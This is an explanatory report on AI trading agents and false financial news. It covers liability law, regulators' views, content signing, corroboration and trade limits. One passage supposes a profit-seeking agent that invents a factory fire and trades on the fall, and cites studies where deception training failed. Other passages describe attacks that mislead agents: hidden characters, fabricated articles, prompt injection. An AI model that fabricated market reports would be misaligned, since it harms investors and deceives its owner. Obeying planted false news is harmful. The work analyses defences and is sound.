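|---|---|
| A goal of profit | Often, since many customers want their agents to make money |
| Permission to publish | Some do, such as the agents on Moltbook |
| An account to trade | Yes, at several brokers and crypto exchanges |
| Readers that act on the report | Yes, though retail agents still manage little money |

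Accounts that AI agents can trade from are now easy to get. Besides Robinhood's service, the crypto exchange Coinbase has since June 2026 let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from customers' accounts within limits the customers set, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). A brokerage connection doesn't let an agent post on social media, but its owner can give it that ability separately. There is no public count of agents that can both trade and post.

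An agent with all four would still have to choose to lie, and developers train their models not to. The experiments with GPT-5.1 and those by El and Zou suggest that this training can fail when deception gives the model an advantage, but neither set tested an agent with a real account and a real audience.

Large investment firms seem further from using AI agents to trade than retail customers do. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders name the risk of rogue agents as one reason they expect to keep their jobs for a while.

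### How much intent matters

Neither American nor European Union law treats an AI agent as a person who can break the rules. A regulator has to find a human or a company responsible, and American and EU law differ on what the regulator must prove about that party's state of mind.

Byrd notes that a pump and dump has counted as securities fraud in the United States since at least the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule under that act, Rule 10b-5, bans untrue statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The person who lies doesn't have to trade or profit, but the SEC must prove intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and some prediction markets, has a similar rule that covers intentional and reckless deception.

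American law also covers some careless false statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the SEC need only prove negligence against someone who obtains money through a false statement in selling securities.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation sets a lower bar for false reports in general. Spreading false information that is likely to mislead the market counts as manipulation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. This is why the French regulator could fine Bloomberg over the Vinci hoax even though its journalists believed the story. EU countries must also criminalize serious manipulation, but only when it is intentional.

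Suppose a Halbrook investor tells an agent to make as much money as possible and lets it use a social media account. The agent invents the fire and bets on the resulting price fall, and the investor finds out a day later. An American case under Rule 10b-5 would be difficult unless the investor had been reckless, for instance by ignoring earlier false posts. A European regulator could argue that the investor ought to have known. Either case would also require deciding who made the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. It is unclear how that applies to a post that no human approved.

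An owner who sees that the report is fake and lets the agent repeat it is in a weaker legal position. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the same court held that someone who knowingly passes on another person's lie to defraud investors can also be liable.

Misleading trades raise the same problem. The American ban on manipulative trading applies only if the trader's purpose was to get others to buy or sell, which is hard to show from a table of expected profits. Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms. This argument is stronger in the United States than in the EU, because under the EU regulation a trade that sends a misleading signal or creates an artificial price can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

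### User, broker or developer

Robinhood treats the agents that customers connect as outside tools and tells customers that they bear the risk of the orders those agents place. On this view, the user is responsible for the agent because the user chose it, gave it a goal and received any profit. But the user may never see what the agent posts.

A broker sees every order an agent places and can refuse it, but can't see or block a post the agent makes through another service. Of the three, only the developer can make every copy of a model less likely to lie, but it usually doesn't know what instructions and tools each customer has added. Holding only one of them responsible would give the other two less reason to prevent harm they could stop.

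Seven Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the SEC to clarify these roles on 23 June 2026. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight, but the letter bears seven names. Foster and Sherman (2026), its lead signatories, requested answers by 31 July to 13 questions:

1. Has the SEC consulted brokers and AI firms about trading by agents?
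2. Has it given any of them formal approval, exemptions or guidance?
3. What safeguards does it require or recommend?
4. What duties and liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
5. Has it required or recommended specific measures, such as caps on funds, positions and order sizes, trade approvals or logs?
6. Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's legal duties?
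7. When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or investment adviser?
8. Must agents, or the people who provide or control them, act in the customer's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records?
9. What analysis has the SEC done of whether particular models can comply with securities law, including the bans on fraud and manipulation?
10. Do rules on the sale and use of customer data cover AI developers?
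11. Could agents with similar training or goals contribute to herding, volatility or manipulation?
12. Has the SEC assessed the risk that agents act on hallucinated, outdated or manipulated information, prompt injection or rumours?
13. Are the SEC's powers sufficient, or must Congress act?

Wang and Saxena emphasise herding when they describe the letter, but only question 11 mentions it. Questions 4, 6, 7 and 8 are about who is responsible. The letter treats agents mainly as readers that false information could mislead. None of its questions is about who would be liable if an agent published a false report itself, though questions 9 and 11 come closest.

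### What supervisors have said

The Bank of England has come nearest to describing an agent that harms a market on purpose. In 2025, its financial policy committee warned that AI models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. The committee had not observed this behavior.

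Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the bank, was more cautious a year later. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026 (Breeden, 2026), she said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift. The bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

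Wang and Saxena cite a mid-2026 warning from the Bank of England that agents could trigger a market meltdown. In the speech, Breeden used the word "meltdown" only to ask whether markets need a switch that stops trading everywhere if faulty models cause one. The speech doesn't mention false reports. On responsibility, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic.

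Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's financial policy committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity. American regulators were at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a public panel for 28 October on whether and how its rules should apply when agents trade for people, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

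## What source authentication can prove

Anyone, including an AI agent, can type "Associated Press" or "Halbrook Pumps" above a false story. Source authentication checks that an item comes from the publisher it names and that nobody has altered it. The usual tool is a digital signature, which a program can check in well under a second. This check would have exposed some of the hoaxes that moved markets, but others would have carried valid signatures.

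### Signing one headline

Suppose a news agency publishes the headline "Halbrook reports minor fire at factory". Signing and checking it takes seven steps:

1. The agency's software calculates a hash of the item, which is a number of fixed length that a public formula produces from any text.
2. It combines the hash with the agency's private key, a secret number, to make the signature.
3. It attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a certain public key belongs to the agency. The public key is a number that matches the private key and that anyone may see.
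4. A separate time-stamping service signs a record of when the signature existed.
5. The trading program calculates the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.
6. It checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate and has not revoked it, and that the agency is on its list of trusted publishers.
7. It compares the time-stamp with the clock and rejects anything too old to trade on.

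Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. In this example, the agency's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the hash of the headline is 4. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

The program gets 4, which matches the hash it calculated itself. Anyone can do the second calculation, but doing the first requires the 7. With numbers this small, an outsider could find the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys are much longer to make that impractical.

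Now somebody changes "minor" to "major" and leaves the signature alone. The new headline has a different hash, say 5, but the check still gives 4, so the program rejects the item. With real hashes, even a tiny edit produces a very different result. SHA-256, a common formula, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a number that begins d7a8fbb3 in the usual notation. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a number that begins e4c4d8f3.

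The best-known standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a statement contains the hash of the item, a summary called the claim contains the hash of that statement, and the signature covers the claim. If someone edits the headline and updates the item's hash in the statement, the statement no longer matches the claim. Correcting the claim breaks the signature. They could sign the new claim with their own key, but the certificate would then name them instead of the agency.

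A digital signature protects only the data included in the hash. The January 2026 version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* standard lets signing software exclude a file's descriptive data from the hash, and for a news photo that data can include the caption. A program that reads only the caption might therefore be trading on unsigned text.

### The publisher and the tool

A valid C2PA signature might not identify a publisher. Since version 2.0, the main signature has identified the camera, program or service that made the file, according to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*. To identify itself, a publisher adds an identity statement under a separate specification. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, a report on an April 2026 industry meeting, describes a draft statement in which the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries call C2PA alone insufficient.

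The trading program also has to check that a name belongs to a real news organisation. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list for this purpose. Under the policy it published in November (IPTC, 2026), the IPTC confirms a publisher's identity, and one of five approved authorities normally issues the certificate. No two organisations on the list may use the same name in their certificates.

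The policy also excludes any certificate that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would verify all the vendor's customers at once. A press release distributor that signs everything it sends out can show that a release came through its system, but a reader still needs other evidence that the company named in the release wrote it.

### Signatures in plain text

Most trading programs read text, which is harder to sign than a photo because a bare headline has no file around it to hold the signature. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, announced in February (C2PA, 2026). The method turns each byte of the signed record into an invisible character and adds these characters to the visible text.

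According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, the invisible record survives copying and pasting. The library removes the record before calculating the hash and converts the remaining text to a standard form, so that two ways of storing the letter "é" don't produce different hashes. It does not verify signatures, so a program that used only this library could check that a headline matched its record, but not who had signed the record.

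The specification recommends the invisible method only where nothing else is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. They accept that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display, so their objection is more about the proper use of Unicode than about whether the method works.

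The length of a signed record is a bigger problem for trading. A record and its certificates usually take up thousands of bytes, and each byte becomes one character. An ordinary post on X, where several of the false reports in earlier cases appeared, can hold only 280 characters.

Security filters may also delete the signatures. Wang and Saxena describe an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues in which hidden text and lookalike letters in one day of headlines cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. A feed that removes invisible characters to stop such attacks would also remove the signatures encoded in them.

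### Email, filings and data feeds

Ordinary email already has signatures that most people never see. Under the DKIM standard, the sender's mail server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature using a public key in the DNS records for the sender's domain, such as halbrook.com. A second standard, DMARC, lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject messages that claim to come from the domain but fail the check. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use both since 2024.

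These checks authenticate a domain, not a company. Someone who registers halbrook-news.com can sign email from it that will pass. The newsroom still has to know which domain Halbrook uses.

American companies file reports through EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Since 2025, the people who submit them have had to log in with individual accounts and a second proof of identity. The signature on a filing is usually just a typed name. Readers trust the filing because they got it from the SEC's website over a secure connection and because the SEC controls who can file.

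EDGAR is a good source for what a company has officially said, but it can be slow. A company generally has four business days to report a major event, so Halbrook could announce a fire on Monday and file on Friday. The SEC also doesn't check most filings for truth before they appear. In November 2016, someone filed a false takeover bid on EDGAR for Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, in the name of a company that had no such plan, and Fitbit's share price jumped. The SEC charged a Virginia man, Robert Murray, with arranging the filing and making about $3,100 from options he had bought minutes earlier.

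Automated contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out under fixed rules, check signatures most thoroughly before money moves. They can't access websites, so services called oracles supply outside facts. In a common design, which the provider Chainlink uses for prices, several operators sign the value they observed, and the contract accepts the result only if enough of the signatures are valid. It then uses the median, so one wrong value does little harm.

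Suppose a contract pays out based on the median of five operators' temperature reports for Paris. If they report 18, 18, 18, 19 and 22°C, the median is 18, and the reading of 22 has no effect. But if all five get their figure from the same airport thermometer and somebody warms it to 22°C, they will all report 22 with valid signatures, and the contract will pay the wrong side.

### Who signs and who checks in 2026

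News organisations have started to sign their work, though mainly pictures and video. The signed samples in the IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* are videos and still images. The IPTC list includes the news agencies Agence France-Presse and NTB, and broadcasters such as Deutsche Welle and RTÉ. The IPTC reports that France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. It also reports that, at a meeting in Tokyo in October, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year.

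Headline adoption figures are less informative. C2PA said in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. A few weeks earlier, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, had said in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that it had 6,000 members. Joining a group is much easier than running a working product, so the figure is probably closer to a count of members than of live applications. The report highlights a Google phone and a Sony video camera.

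There seems to be no public evidence that any news feed for traders, or any AI agent at a retail broker, checks C2PA signatures or the IPTC list before an order is placed. Wang and Saxena describe the feeds that trading agents read as open and unauthenticated. Professional newswires protect their connections, so a subscriber can be confident that a story came from the wire. But if the subscriber passes the story on, the next reader can't check where it came from.

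The low rate of signing makes a strict check expensive. Suppose a program rejects every item without a valid signature. Its false-positive rate is:

false-positive rate = genuine items without a valid signature / all genuine items

A program that accepts only signed items blocks every unsigned fake, but it also rejects genuine items that publishers haven't signed. If a feed carries 1,000 genuine items a day and publishers have signed 50 of them, the program rejects the other 950, a false-positive rate of 95%.

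A narrower rule would copy the one for email. Publishers could promise to sign everything they publish, and the program would reject an unsigned item only if it carried the name of a publisher that had made this promise. That would stop most forgeries in those publishers' names and reject very little genuine news. It would not stop the original Halbrook post, which was anonymous and did not use a publisher's name.

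### A genuine signature on a false story

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this item, and that a certificate authority had linked the key to the named organisation. A trusted time-stamp shows that the signature existed by a certain time, but neither the signature nor the time-stamp shows that the item is true.

Source authentication does not prove that a report is true, and the operators of these systems say so. The IPTC makes no claims about the truth of what its listed publishers report. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should cover only whether the information in a signed record belongs to the item, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not whether it is good or bad. In April 2025, for example, CNBC and Reuters both carried the false claim of a tariff pause, so their signatures on it would have been valid.

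The altered map of Myrnohrad is a harder case because a signature's value as evidence depends partly on what the signer does before signing. If the Institute for the Study of War had signed each map by hand after a final review, the unauthorised edit might never have been signed. But software that automatically signed every saved version would have given the false map a valid signature.

The table applies this to seven known cases. Each column shows whether a signature at that point would have exposed the false or outdated report. A "yes" assumes readers would have rejected an unsigned item.

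| Case | Signed by the account or distributor | Signed by the newsroom | Signed by the company or agency concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account: AP, 2013 | No, the hackers controlled the account | Yes, if AP kept its key away from the account | Does not apply |
| Hijacked account: SEC, 2024 | No, for the same reason | Does not apply | Yes, if the SEC kept its key away from the account |
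| False release on a real distributor: Emulex, 2000 | No, Internet Wire accepted the release | No, a real news service published the headline | Yes |
| False release sent by email: Vinci, 2016 | Only if Bloomberg compared the domain with Vinci's own | No, Bloomberg's journalists published the headlines | Yes |
| False bid filed on EDGAR: Fitbit, 2016 | No, EDGAR accepted the filing | Does not apply | No, the bidder files a bid, not the target |
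| Impostor account: Eli Lilly, 2022 | Only if the mark identified the account's real owner | Does not apply | Yes |
| Old story taken as new: United Airlines, 2008 | No | Only if readers checked the original date | No, United did not write the story |

Checking for the company's or agency's own signature catches four of the seven fakes, more than any other method, because those four were presented as official announcements. It can't help with a story that a company would never announce, such as a newspaper's investigation of its accounts. If a trading program required Halbrook's signature on all bad news about Halbrook, the company could stop the program from trading on any such story by refusing to sign it.

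Like a signature, the paid verification badge in the Lilly case showed that the platform had approved something about the account. Many readers took it as proof of identity, but it proved only that somebody had paid. A program could make the same mistake with a certificate if its designer didn't find out what the authority had checked.

The story in the United case was genuine but out of date. In September 2008 a Florida newspaper's website displayed a 2002 article about the airline's bankruptcy, and Google's news service picked it up as new. United had left bankruptcy in 2006. Its shares lost about three quarters of their value before the exchange halted trading, and they ended the day about 11% down.

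A 2002 signature on that story would still have been valid in 2008, because the newspaper really had published it. Only the time-stamp would have shown that the story was six years old. Even the time-stamp could have failed to show this if the website had signed the page again when it republished the story, because a new time-stamp shows when someone signed the item, not when the events happened. Kaptur reports that experts now recommend adding the organisation's signature at publication, so it makes sense to sign the original publication date as part of the item.

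### Stolen keys and late revocation

A thief with an agency's private key can sign anything in its name. Agencies can store the key in a device that never releases it, but someone who takes over the connected computer may still be able to request signatures. If the login details the AP hackers obtained had also given them access to a signing system, their false report would have passed every signature check.

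The usual remedy for a stolen key is to revoke its certificate. Once the agency reports the theft, the certificate authority marks the certificate as invalid, and programs that check it get a warning. The IPTC requires its approved authorities to make publishers report any mishandling of a key, and to revoke the certificate when they do. Industry rules for email certificates, one of the types the IPTC accepts, give an authority up to 24 hours to revoke a certificate after it receives evidence that the key was stolen.

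Trading is much faster than revocation. In the AP case, prices fell and recovered in about six minutes. Suppose a thief signs a false Halbrook story at 10:00:00 and an agent checks the certificate and sells at 10:00:05. The agency notices at 10:04, and the authority revokes the certificate at 10:30. When the agent checked, the authority would have correctly answered that the certificate was valid.

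The false story may keep passing the check after 10:30. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a time-stamp lets a program confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the authority has since revoked it. This keeps the signatures on old photographs from expiring. But the thief's story has a time-stamp of 10:00, before the revocation, so it passes like any other item the agency signed that morning unless the authority dates the revocation back to the theft.

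The C2PA standard allows a program to skip the online revocation check, and the result then notes the omission without reporting a failure. A designer who wants an agent to trade quickly has a reason to skip the check. The check would make little difference in the first seconds after a key is stolen, but it matters more when thieves use the key for days.

A flaw in the signing tool can have the same effect as a stolen key. According to the Wikipedia article *Content Credentials*, someone found a flaw in a Nikon camera in 2025 that let false images carry valid signatures, and Nikon revoked the certificates. Anyone who relied on such an image before the revocation would have had no warning.

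### When the signature gets lost

Many genuine stories would reach a trading program without their signatures, even if every publisher signed. Kaptur reports that the cryptography works, but that older newsroom tools strip the signed records when a file comes in, that converting a file changes its hash so it no longer matches the record, and that delivery networks often send the file without the record.

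Text feeds change their contents even more. An aggregator might shorten a headline, translate it, or reduce a 600-word article to one line. Each change produces a new hash, so the original signature no longer matches. A scoring service like RavenPack sends its customers numbers, leaving no text to check.

The aggregator could solve part of this problem by checking the original signature and then signing its own summary. The C2PA standard supports such chains. When software builds a new item from an older signed one, it must check the older item and record the result. The trading program would then have the aggregator's signed record that the agency's signature was valid. It would still rely on the aggregator to summarise the story correctly, as the subscribers who received wrong scores for the NetSuite story relied on the scoring service.

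An AI agent may itself lose the record of where a message came from once it has absorbed the message into its working text or memory, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*. An agent that reads a signed report and an anonymous post in the morning might remember only "fire at Halbrook" in the afternoon. Hu and colleagues also note that an authenticated message can still contain a prompt injection, so signed messages still need the other defences.

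In the safest design, ordinary code checks the signature and stores the result in a separate field that the model can't change. Telling the model that a story is authentic would be weaker, because a false story could include the same statement. Wang and Saxena's agent responded to outward signs of credibility in the text, so it might treat that statement like a real result from the checking software.

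### People without a recognised key

The first person to report a real fire at Halbrook's factory may be a neighbour with a phone. That person has no certificate from the IPTC, so a program that trades only on signed news from listed publishers would ignore the report.

Technology can help the neighbour a little. Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* describes services that collect evidence of a person's identity and let them attach it to their work. A phone such as Google's Pixel 10 can sign a photo when it takes one. But proof of the neighbour's name doesn't show whether they are reliable, and a camera will sign a photo of a picture on a screen just as it would a photo of a real fire.

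A common objection is that signing favours large publishers, and it has some force. The IPTC's approved authorities must confirm that an applicant is a real organisation registered in a supported country, which rules out many individual reporters. The IPTC calls its requirements "potentially restrictive" and says the restrictions help it manage the number of publishers during the early rollout. According to Kaptur, since 2026 a signature has also had to come from an approved tool to validate as trusted.

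Much of this unfairness comes from the lists, not the signatures. Anyone can create a pair of keys, and the C2PA standard lets a program keep a private list of extra certificates to accept. A trader who follows Halbrook could add the factory town's weekly newspaper, which might well report a local fire before a national broadcaster. The trader could also accept a blogger's key after months of accurate reports signed with it, without learning the blogger's name.

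Signing may even help lesser-known outlets. Kaptur also describes a Norwegian project's study of about 2,000 news consumers in three countries, in which showing where an image came from raised people's trust in both the image and the outlet. Trust rose most for the outlets that people had trusted least at the start. The study did not measure whether the outlets were accurate, though, and a trading program may respond quite differently from a person.

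The objection remains strong where customers keep the default list, as most probably will. A broker that blocked all unlisted sources would decide whose news those customers' agents could act on. Blocking them would also improve safety less than the broker might expect, because large publishers spread false news too, as Bloomberg did in the Vinci case.

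## Corroboration and limits on action

A false report of a fire at Halbrook's factory can match a true one word for word, so a filter that reads only the post has to treat both the same way. If it blocks 90% of such false reports, it also blocks 90% of true reports with the same wording.

### What a text filter can catch

Many fakes differ from genuine news in style, so a filter can work for a while. Lu and Zhang tried one that measures how predictable an article's words are to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than a journalist's. They set it to reject 5% of genuine articles, and it removed all their false ones. After they slightly changed how they generated the false articles, it caught only 31%, and the rest still flipped 67% of the eligible forecasts. Predictability is also a poor sign of falsehood. A company may use a language model to write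 a true press release, and Jakob wrote the Emulex hoax long before such models existed.

The attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a filter, because attacks never succeed against a program that ignores all news. Suppose one filter stops 90% of false reports and blocks 30% of genuine ones, while another stops 60% and blocks 2%. The first may just be set to reject more reports. To compare them, a tester has to adjust both until they block the same share of genuine reports, say 5%, and then count the false reports that get through. Wang and Saxena recommend judging every defence this way and publishing results for a range of settings instead of one.

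Such a test must also include the kind of genuine news that traders care about. Zhang and Stadie had forecasting models read each passage separately and discard any they judged fabricated. This removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, but it caught only 35% of articles that were genuine except for one altered fact. It also removed 34% of the genuine passages that the system had found and 47% of the recent genuine articles that the researchers added as a control. Testing only on the passages the system had found would have understated how much genuine news the filter removes.

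### What a second source is worth

A second source can supply information that the first text lacks. Bayes' rule shows how much this should change a program's belief:

odds after both reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

The odds are the chance that the event happened divided by the chance that it didn't. A report's likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would publish it if the event happened, divided by the chance that the source would publish it if the event didn't happen. For a second report, both chances have to take the first report as given.

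Suppose a severe fire hits Halbrook's factory on one day in 1,000, so the odds before any report are about 0.001. The town's newspaper reports 80% of such fires on its website within minutes, and it wrongly reports one on 0.4% of days. The likelihood ratio of its report is therefore 0.8/0.004, or 200, which raises the odds to 0.2, a 17% chance. The fire is still unlikely because the newspaper's false reports are more common than severe fires.

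A local radio station with the same record then sends its own reporter, who also reports a fire. The odds rise to 0.2 × 200 = 40, a chance of 98%.

Now suppose the station just reads out the newspaper's story. It would have done so whether or not there was a fire, so the broadcast's likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a fire stays at 17%. A program that receives two headlines from two outlets may be unable to tell these cases apart.

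Many real cases fall in between. If the station calls the fire brigade first, and this stops half of the false stories but none of the true ones, its ratio is 2 and the chance rises to 29%.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much weight partly dependent reports deserve. In their example, three reports from one source agree, and each report is right 65% of the time. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true before the reports, their weights imply that the chance should rise to 86% if the reports' errors are independent, 74% if the correlation between the reports is 0.3, 69% if it is 0.6, and 65% if the reports are copies.

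A simple remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly. When the reports had independent errors, the instruction moved their answers further from the correct probability because it made them ignore real evidence. It made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. The researchers told the models how closely the reports depended on each other, which a trading program would rarely know.

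### Copies that look like confirmation

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text. They linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many matching articles.

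They then labelled 150 of the linked pairs, with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs both outlets had used the same news agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 shared licensed material, eight reproduced the same press release, and in one pair an outlet had republished the other's article. The other 27 had been linked by mistake because of shared text such as login pages. A program could look for a news agency's credit, but it would need a separate record of who owns each outlet.

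Rewriting a report hides its link to the original from the matching software, which found 92% of the reprints that the researchers had edited lightly but none of the 600 rewrites they made with three language models. They also checked whether a later report named people or places that the earlier one had not, as independent reporting usually does. This check separated the machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but identified only 17% of the articles that real newsrooms had based on a shared source.

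Language models can treat copies of a single report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a note that the three reports were one wire story reduced Gemini's rate to zero but left phi4's at 82%. With the note, Gemini also rejected nearly all the true claims, because it had no other evidence about these people.

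Removing the copies before the model reads them is more promising. In a test with claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, the researchers showed phi4 only one report from each group of linked copies. With the copies included, phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims, depending on the type of copy. With them removed, it accepted 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with extra invented details. It also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The method doesn't work on outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other's text. It would probably also have missed the link between CNBC's spoken discussion of the tariff pause and the Reuters headline that followed.

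### Aggregators and debates

Dividing a trading decision among several AI agents seems to offer a second opinion. In their October study, Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three multi-agent designs. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In an aggregator design, separate analysts study the company's finances, its price chart and market sentiment, and an aggregator weighs their views before the trader acts. In a debate, three analysts form their own views and exchange them over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

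Each design made 200 decisions across eight stocks when given false information. The first results column counts changes from the single agent's normal decision, and the second counts changes from the design's own.

| Design | Changed from the single agent's decision | Changed from its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Aggregator | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

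The debate failed because all three analysts had read the same false item. Their agreement looked like three confirmations to the trader, but it all came from one source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a model family, a set of documents or a tool.

Debate may work better on other tasks. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it did no better than a majority vote when one of three agents had false information. It did better than the vote when two or all three had it, most clearly for two of the three models tested. A model could partly answer those test questions from its own knowledge, but discussion alone cannot establish whether a factory burned down this morning.

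The aggregator's 9% is the best result in the study, but it doesn't show that corroboration works, because the three analysts studied the same feed from different angles and none had a second source. The false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, and the attack failed because the trader received a cautious summary and did not act. A real fire would also be missing from Halbrook's accounts and price chart in the first minute, so the same design might ignore it.

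Wang and Saxena measured the aggregator's false-positive rate at about zero, but only on ordinary news. The design normally traded one of the eight stocks, as the single agent did, so it did not cause a large drop in activity. These results don't show what happens when urgent news is true, which could be tested by giving the aggregator genuine reports of disasters.

Forecasting systems can keep their sources more separate by making several forecasts from different articles. Zhang and Stadie split a news archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each, and took the median. One false article could then affect only one forecast, and the reversal rate fell from 82% to 14%. The protection fails once false articles reach most of the forecasts. When Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each article, one false article flipped no more medians than would be expected by chance, but five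 flipped 52%.

Combining the split archive with the passage filter kept reversals at about the chance level against four false articles, but not against sixteen altered ones. Even with no false articles, the combination changed 29% of the system's decisions, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the system unchanged. It also discarded 39% of the genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast. A system that searches the open web can't use the split because it doesn't control the archive.

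### When corroboration misses some agents

A market can crash even when corroboration protects half of the agents in it. In their September simulation, Wang and Saxena added a rule that an agent could act on the fake headline only if a second source confirmed it. When the rule worked perfectly, no agent sold on the headline. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800 agents, the market crashed in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

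In both cases 200 agents were still free to sell, and in the earlier runs 200 had nearly always been enough to cause a crash. Corroboration therefore prevents a crash only if it brings the number of misled agents below what the market can absorb. The rule also did not stop agents that sold because the price was falling. When the researchers added the fast halt and hard limits, no run crashed, even though corroboration still missed half of the agents.

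Random failures may be easier to handle than shared ones. If a second outlet copies the first, every agent that counts outlets will accept the same false confirmation, and the rule will fail for all 400 at once.

### The price of waiting

Waiting for a second source costs money when the first report is true. Let p be the chance that it is true, G the gain from acting now instead of waiting if it is true, and L the loss from acting now if it is false. Acting now is better on average when:

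p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

Suppose an agent holds 80 Halbrook shares and can sell now, while others are selling, at an average of $46.50. If the fire is real and the agent waits, it will get $43 a share, so selling now gains $3.50 a share, or $280. If the story is false, the price will return to $50, so selling now loses $280. The agent should therefore sell only if the chance of a fire is above 50%.

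With the newspaper's report alone, the chance was 17%, and selling would lose about $185 on average. The expected loss is the same if the radio station copied the story. With two independent reports, the chance is 98%, and selling would gain about $269 on average.

The threshold falls if waiting is more expensive. If a real fire would push the price to $30 before anyone confirmed it, G is $1,320 and the threshold is 17.5%, so one newspaper report is almost enough. But the estimate of G comes partly from the unconfirmed report itself. A story about a worse fire lowers the threshold without adding any evidence, so a program should treat a trade cautiously if it looks urgent only because the story is dramatic.

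A slow agent has less reason to sell before a story is confirmed. If it would sell last, at $43, and the price would stay there after a real fire, selling early gains nothing. If the story is false, the sale costs $7 a share. An AI agent that takes minutes to decide is often in this position.

### Smaller trades on weaker evidence

A program doesn't have to choose between selling everything and waiting. Wang and Saxena propose giving each report a trust score between 0 and 1 and limiting the trade in proportion:

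largest change in the position = trust score × the normal limit

The score would draw on market data, a table of companies, and agreement between sources. Wording that sounds credible should not raise it, because such wording swayed their agent.

Suppose the normal limit is all 80 shares and the score is the probability from Bayes' rule. The agent could sell 13 shares after the newspaper's report, and up to 78 in total after independent confirmation. This puts only a small part of the holding at risk if the story is false, but if it is true, the agent still owns 67 shares when the confirmation arrives and gets less for them.

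This seems to conflict with the decision rule, under which the program would sell nothing at 17%. The rule is better on average if the program has accurate values for p, G and L. In practice it has to estimate all three, and a sliding limit reduces the damage from a bad estimate.

The limit is more useful when many agents follow it. If a hundred agents each sell 13 shares, they sell 1,300 in total, fewer than the 2,000 that buyers are waiting to take at $50. The price doesn't fall unless those buyers leave, so the false report no longer produces the drop a short seller expected.

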